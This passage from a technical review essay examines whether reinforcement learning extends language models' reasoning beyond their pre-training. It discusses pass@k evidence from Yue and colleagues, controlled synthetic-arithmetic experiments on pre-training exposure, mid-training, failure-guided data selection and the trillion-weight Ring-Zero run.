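The experiments on combining skills did not show what a model must already know before reinforcement learning can help it. Researchers cannot find this out from ordinary models, because developers seldom publish all the pre-training data. Some researchers have therefore pre-trained small models from scratch on problems they generated themselves. Reinforcement learning enabled these models to solve problems beyond the range of their pre-training, but only when the practice problems were just outside that range and the pre-training had already included the basic material.

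### Why failure is a poor measure of distance

Explaining a model's failure by a distribution gap is circular if the failure is the only evidence of the gap. Suppose a model cannot solve six-move Blocksworld puzzles, and someone says this is because the puzzles lie far from its pre-training data. If reinforcement learning then succeeds, they can say the puzzles were closer than they looked, and if it fails, they can say the puzzles were too far away, so neither result could show that the explanation is wrong.

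In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring more than the pass rate before training begins. The two measurements are how often the model samples a complete solution and how reliably it carries out each step when given the correct intermediate results. A model that rarely completes a solution but handles every step well has trouble combining steps, while a model that does badly on both measurements probably lacks some of the skills. Because the diagnosis is made before reinforcement learning, the outcome of training can contradict it.

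In tests with three small models, some versions carried out every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of fine-tuning on combined steps, they produced some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. This agrees with what Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in modular arithmetic. However, the test results depend on how a solution is divided into steps, and researchers cannot tell from a low score whether the skill was missing from the pre-training data unless they control that data.

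### The case that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions likelier

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that reinforcement learning does not give language models new abilities. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The mathematics models included Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights.

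The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and then usually overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version.

They also trained the 7-billion-weight model themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and followed its progress with GRPO:

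| Updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model ended up solving about 43 fewer of the 821 new problems within 256 attempts than the base model did, though the gap was small at first. Five other algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on the new problems, so some matched the base model but none clearly beat it.

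The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not.

A model given hundreds of attempts can hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each, and for 24 of these at least one answer contained valid reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, even though a program that passes every test is nearly impossible to guess.

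Another possible explanation is that training makes a model's answers less varied, so repeated attempts help less. The researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were about as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still fell behind the base model when both had many attempts.

Their most persuasive evidence is a comparison with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did much better than its base model however many attempts they allowed. The measure can therefore detect new abilities when another form of training adds them.

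Another, weaker argument from Yue and colleagues is that the base model gives the trained model's answers low perplexity, which means a high average probability per token. They tested this on only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a single decisive step. If the base model gives one token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is only about 1.4% higher than if that token were certain. The answer can therefore have low perplexity even though the base model would almost never write it.

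The researchers suggest that pre-training both enables and limits a language model's search for rewarded answers. A language model has far more possible actions than a program that plays Go, so it could not find rewards from scratch. Pre-training leads it to sensible answers, but attempts that depart from what it has learned are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so reinforcement learning discourages them.

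*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar finding on easier problems. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong when always choosing the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. But it was right on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were well within its reach and provide little evidence about problems with pass rates near zero.

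### What the training problems could teach

According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the developers of ProRL, a method for long training runs, reply that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of problem and stopped too soon. The second objection does not fit the Omni-MATH run well, because results at 256 attempts got worse as training continued, and more of the same training would probably not have reversed that.

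The choice of problems is a better target. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that pre-training already covers standard mathematics and programming well. The base model can already take every step these problems require, so it has little new to learn from practising on them.

The Omni-MATH figures support part of this reply. The base model failed about a third of the training problems in all 256 attempts, so the set contained problems it could not ordinarily solve. But with eight rollouts per problem, nearly all the groups for those problems would have contained no correct answer, and the model would have learned nothing from them. The training set had no easier versions of these problems that would have made a first success more likely. E2H Reasoner, h1 and DELTA supplied easier tasks of this kind or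 partial credit, and their developers reported gains when models were allowed many attempts per problem.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes an attempt to add the missing steps. In each of three rounds, the researchers chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to these 20 problems, then continued with GRPO. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The gain is large for so few worked solutions, but because a teacher wrote them, it may come as much from distillation as from reinforcement learning, which would fit Yue and colleagues' results.

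### Problems just beyond the pre-trained range

Zhang and colleagues avoided these uncertainties by controlling all of their models' training data. Each problem began as a diagram of quantities and the calculations that connect them. A program filled in the numbers and turned the diagram into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or schools in a city. In a very short problem, a city might have three high schools, as many elementary schools as high schools, and two medical schools. The model has to calculate the total number of schools, 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

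The number of operations in a problem measures its difficulty, and the same calculation can appear in different stories. The researchers could therefore independently vary a problem's depth and the familiarity of its wording. They also removed exact duplicates, so no test problem appeared in training. An answer counted as correct only if the final result, every required intermediate value and the quantities each value depended on were correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

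The models had 100 million weights and learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. After this pre-training, they solved nearly all such problems within 128 attempts. They solved some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then applied GRPO with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges:

| Operations in the practice problems | Position relative to pre-training |
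|---|---|
| 7–10 | Inside the range |
| 9–12 | Partly outside |
| 11–14 | Just outside |
| 17–20 | Far outside |

On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy with one attempt but not with 128, whichever range the model practised on. Practising on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 percentage points. Practice problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce comparable gains.

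Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the dispute tested material that the base model had covered to different degrees in pre-training. It had largely covered the material Yue and colleagues used, but not the material used by the researchers who found new abilities. Zhang and colleagues recommend training a model on problems that it fails in one attempt but solves in several, and choosing new ones as it improves.

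A model that already solves nearly every problem inside the pre-trained range within 128 attempts cannot improve much on that measure, so the lack of improvement there is less informative than it seems. The same applies to MATH-500, one of Yue and colleagues' benchmarks, where the base model solved 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts. Their Omni-MATH test left much more room for improvement, so it remains good evidence that ordinary training can fail to extend the range of problems a model can solve.

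The models do improve on longer problems, but as with the longest h1 chains, the gains may come from more reliable steps rather than a new kind of reasoning. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but the gains are useful either way to someone who wants the model to solve the target task.

### How much a model must have seen

The second experiment varied how familiar the stories were. The pre-training data included problems with two to 20 operations in one kind of story, context A. For another kind, context B, the data included only the simplest problems, with two operations, and the researchers varied how many there were. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of problems from both contexts, with two to 20 operations.

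When context B made up none of the pre-training data, or only 0.1%, the model did not learn to solve problems in that context during reinforcement learning. With 1%, it learned to solve even problems with 20 operations. When the share was at least 1%, accuracy with 128 attempts rose by up to 60 percentage points. The model had seen no long problems in context B before reinforcement learning, so a small number of simple examples was enough for it to transfer the longer calculations from context A.

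Zhang and colleagues also compared the structure of the model's correct solutions with the structure of those from context A. On problems with up to ten operations, the model mostly reused familiar structures. On longer problems, it produced more structures that differed from those in context A, especially if it had seen enough of context B.

Easier problems did not help the models with too little exposure to context B. The reinforcement learning data already included context B problems of every length, down to two operations, but even the shortest were apparently too unfamiliar to provide a useful start.

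The threshold lies between 0.1% and 1% in this set-up, but it is not a general constant. If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% of the pre-training data is about 100 million tokens. The experiment does not separate the effect of the share from that of the amount. The models also had a vocabulary of only 2,200 tokens and were pre-trained only on generated problems. A large model's training data includes most ordinary words in many settings, so it may need far fewer examples of a new kind of story. A new programming language, such as the one for the Manufactoria puzzles, might be closer to the case with no exposure, although partial credit was enough to start learning on those puzzles.

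### Long chains, distractions and missing causes

A target can differ from the pre-training data in more than length. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* describes stories in which people exchange objects. Depth is the number of events that affect the object in question. Complexity depends on how many other people and exchanges surround those events, and how much they overlap. A short chain of events among many others can be harder to follow than a long chain with nothing else happening.

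The researchers pre-trained a model with 107 million weights on stories of depth up to four, at the two lowest of six levels of complexity. They tested it on all 60 combinations of ten depths and six levels. They compared 15 ways to choose practice problems for GRPO, each using a total of 220,000 problems. Practice that varied both depth and complexity gave broader gains than practice that varied only one. This extends Zhang and colleagues' advice, since problems can lie just outside the pre-trained range in more than one direction.

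The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the direction of reasoning. In a deductive problem, the model follows the exchanges forward to work out who ends up with the red ball. In an abductive problem, it is given the result and has to find a missing event or the original owner. Training on deductive problems also helped on combinations of depth and complexity that the training had not covered. After training on abductive problems, the share of problems from uncovered combinations that the model solved within 128 attempts fell, on average, below the pre-trained model's level.

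This is a second example, with known pre-training data, of reinforcement learning reducing what a model can solve with many attempts. The comparison between the two kinds of reasoning is not quite fair, since each run included 140,000 deductive problems and only 60,000 abductive ones. Inferring rules and drawing analogies, which the researchers also tested, did carry over with just 10,000 problems each. But those tasks used fixed family relationships and depended much less on depth or complexity, so their new combinations were probably less challenging.

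Fourth, practice on analogies raised accuracy considerably with one attempt but only slightly with 128. The researchers suggest that a simple mapping solves many analogies, so training reinforces that pattern without producing others. Accuracy on deductive problems improved on both measures. Whether reinforcement learning appears to add abilities can thus depend on the type of task, even when the model, algorithm and pre-training data are the same.

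### Moving the base model closer to the target

Easier tasks help the model learn to solve hard ones during reinforcement learning. Alternatively, developers can prepare the model beforehand through mid-training, in which they continue pre-training on a narrower set of material that resembles the later tasks. The model learns by predicting the text of worked solutions, so it does not need to find any correct answers itself.

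Zhang and colleagues compared mid-training and reinforcement learning on their arithmetic problems. They gave the model problems with 11 to 14 operations in both stages and varied how they split a fixed computing budget between the two. On problems in that range, spending 20% of the budget on reinforcement learning and the rest on mid-training gave the best accuracy with one attempt. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had covered, giving most of the budget to reinforcement learning after a shorter period of mid-training worked better. Combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems.

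The budgets may not have been equal. Mid-training alone used one billion tokens. By the paper's formula, 100 updates with 1,024 problems each and six rollouts per problem are equivalent to about 2.1 billion tokens. If the run with reinforcement learning alone did use that much, the benefit of mid-training is larger than it appears in the comparison.

Mid-training may also explain why Qwen models often respond better to reinforcement learning than Llama models do. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which Llama models caught up with stronger Qwen models after mid-training on structured reasoning. This complicates the earlier comparisons between base models, because two models of similar size may have been trained very differently before reinforcement learning. Higher accuracy before reinforcement learning also doesn't reliably predict a better result afterwards. Qu cites work by Kang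 and colleagues in which models that scored better after fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning. Success over many attempts predicted the final result better.

### Choosing pre-training text from a model's failures

Mid-training usually takes billions of tokens, which developers choose by topic or by hand. In *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026), the model's own mistakes determine the choice. The procedure has four steps:

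1. Train the model with GRPO and collect its rollouts.
2. Find short phrases that appear mostly in rollouts that fail.
3. Search a public pre-training corpus for these phrases and collect the text around them, 35 million tokens in total.
4. Continue pre-training the base model on this text, then repeat the same reinforcement learning.

For a small model solving grade-school problems, the phrases were signs of fruitless checking, such as "let's recheck". For stronger models working on mathematics and science, they named particular operations, such as "the inverse of A", where A is a matrix. The phrases mark points from which the model rarely recovers, but they do not cause the failures.

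Reinforcement learning did little to remove these weak points. In one run, overall accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of rollouts containing the marked phrases stayed between 5% and 7%. Late in that run, 46% of the problems with such a rollout also had at least one correct rollout among their five, so the model could often solve a problem that it failed to solve from one of these points.

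To check that the choice of text mattered, Wang and Chen also continued pre-training on the same amount of text that they had found with neutral phrases, such as "step 1". Some of their results after reinforcement learning were:

| Base model and test | No extra text | Neutral phrases | Phrases from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights, before mid-training: GSM8K | 37.4% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
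| Same model, after mid-training: GSM8K | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Same model, after mid-training: mixed questions | 52.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights: mixed questions | 72.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights: mathematics and science | 31.7% | 32.5% | 34.3% |

The text chosen from failures beat the neutral text in 10 of 11 settings, but the individual gains are modest. Most come from a single training run, and accuracy varied by about one point between runs that differed only in their random seed. In the first row, the gain was 2.0 points over neutral text but only 0.8 points over no extra text, because the neutral text lowered accuracy. In the third row, accuracy was highest without any extra text.

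Increasing the amount from 35 million tokens to a billion lowered the first model's accuracy to 33.4%. Before reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-weight Qwen model's average on eight mathematics and science tests rose from 37.5% to 40.5% with 35 million tokens but dropped to 18.8% with a billion.

The extra text seemed most useful for missing operations. With the 4-billion-parameter model, rollouts containing "the inverse of A" succeeded 0% of the time before the repair and 49.9% afterwards. This increase does not show that the model could now solve the problems it had failed, because the phrase also appeared in 2,219 rollouts instead of 56, and many of these may have been for problems on which the model had not used it before.

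The extra text also had a small effect on how many problems the model could solve at all. On MATH-500, the 1.7-billion-weight base model solved 91.2% of the problems within 32 attempts. It solved 90.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 92.2% with the extra text before reinforcement learning. Out of 500 problems, that is five more than the base model and eight more than ordinary training, differences too small to be strong evidence.

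The search also produced evidence that some failures are not distribution gaps. Each checking phrase was common in the mid-training data, typically appearing in about 57,000 documents. Phrases associated with high accuracy, such as one about cutting pizza, appeared in about 950. The small model's training data contained "let's recheck" many times, but the model had not learned what to do next. Phrase counts are a crude measure of what a model learns from text, but these failures clearly did not come from unfamiliar wording.

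### Ring-Zero: the limits at a trillion weights

Models with 100 million weights make controlled experiments affordable, but they may not show effects that appear only in large models. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model with a trillion weights, of which 63 billion are active for each token. It also applies the same kind of training to a smaller model with 104 billion weights. On AIME 2024, the large model reached 89% after 3,600 updates in the first stage, while the smaller one reached about 71% after 5,200.

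Tang and colleagues tracked the share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts. It rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy with one attempt kept improving. They conclude that reinforcement learning first discovers solutions and then makes them more reliable. Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can therefore miss the early gain. Yue and colleagues saw no such rise on Omni-MATH with their much smaller model, so the early rise may depend on the model's size, the training problems or the algorithm.

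The paper also contains the clearest argument against keeping many easy problems. Tang and colleagues found that the model could solve 67.6% of their mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, and they treat short solutions as a sign of easy problems. They argue that training on problems in these natural proportions wastes computation and slows learning, so harder problems should replace the easy ones as the model improves. Their figures describe the mix of problems but do not compare training runs with and without the easy ones.

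Their advice is compatible with using easier sub-tasks for weaker models. A problem that the trillion-weight model always solves produces zero advantages, while a small model's only measured successes came on a single-move Blocksworld puzzle. Tang and colleagues also began with simpler problems, switched to harder ones after 2,800 updates, and raised the limit on answer length in stages from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

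*Ring-Zero* argues that reinforcement learning cannot invent a mathematical concept or proof technique that the pre-training data lack, so pre-trained knowledge sets a rigid upper limit. The exposure experiment supports a version of this claim, since its models could not learn a context they had barely seen. *Ring-Zero* offers no comparable test, because the researchers did not vary the pre-training data. It describes the solutions that appeared early in training as abilities that had been "dormant" since pre-training. On that reading, whether the model learns something determines whether it counts as already present, which is the same circularity as inferring a distribution gap from failure. Testing the limit at this scale would require removing a technique from the pre-training data and seeing whether reinforcement learning could recover it.
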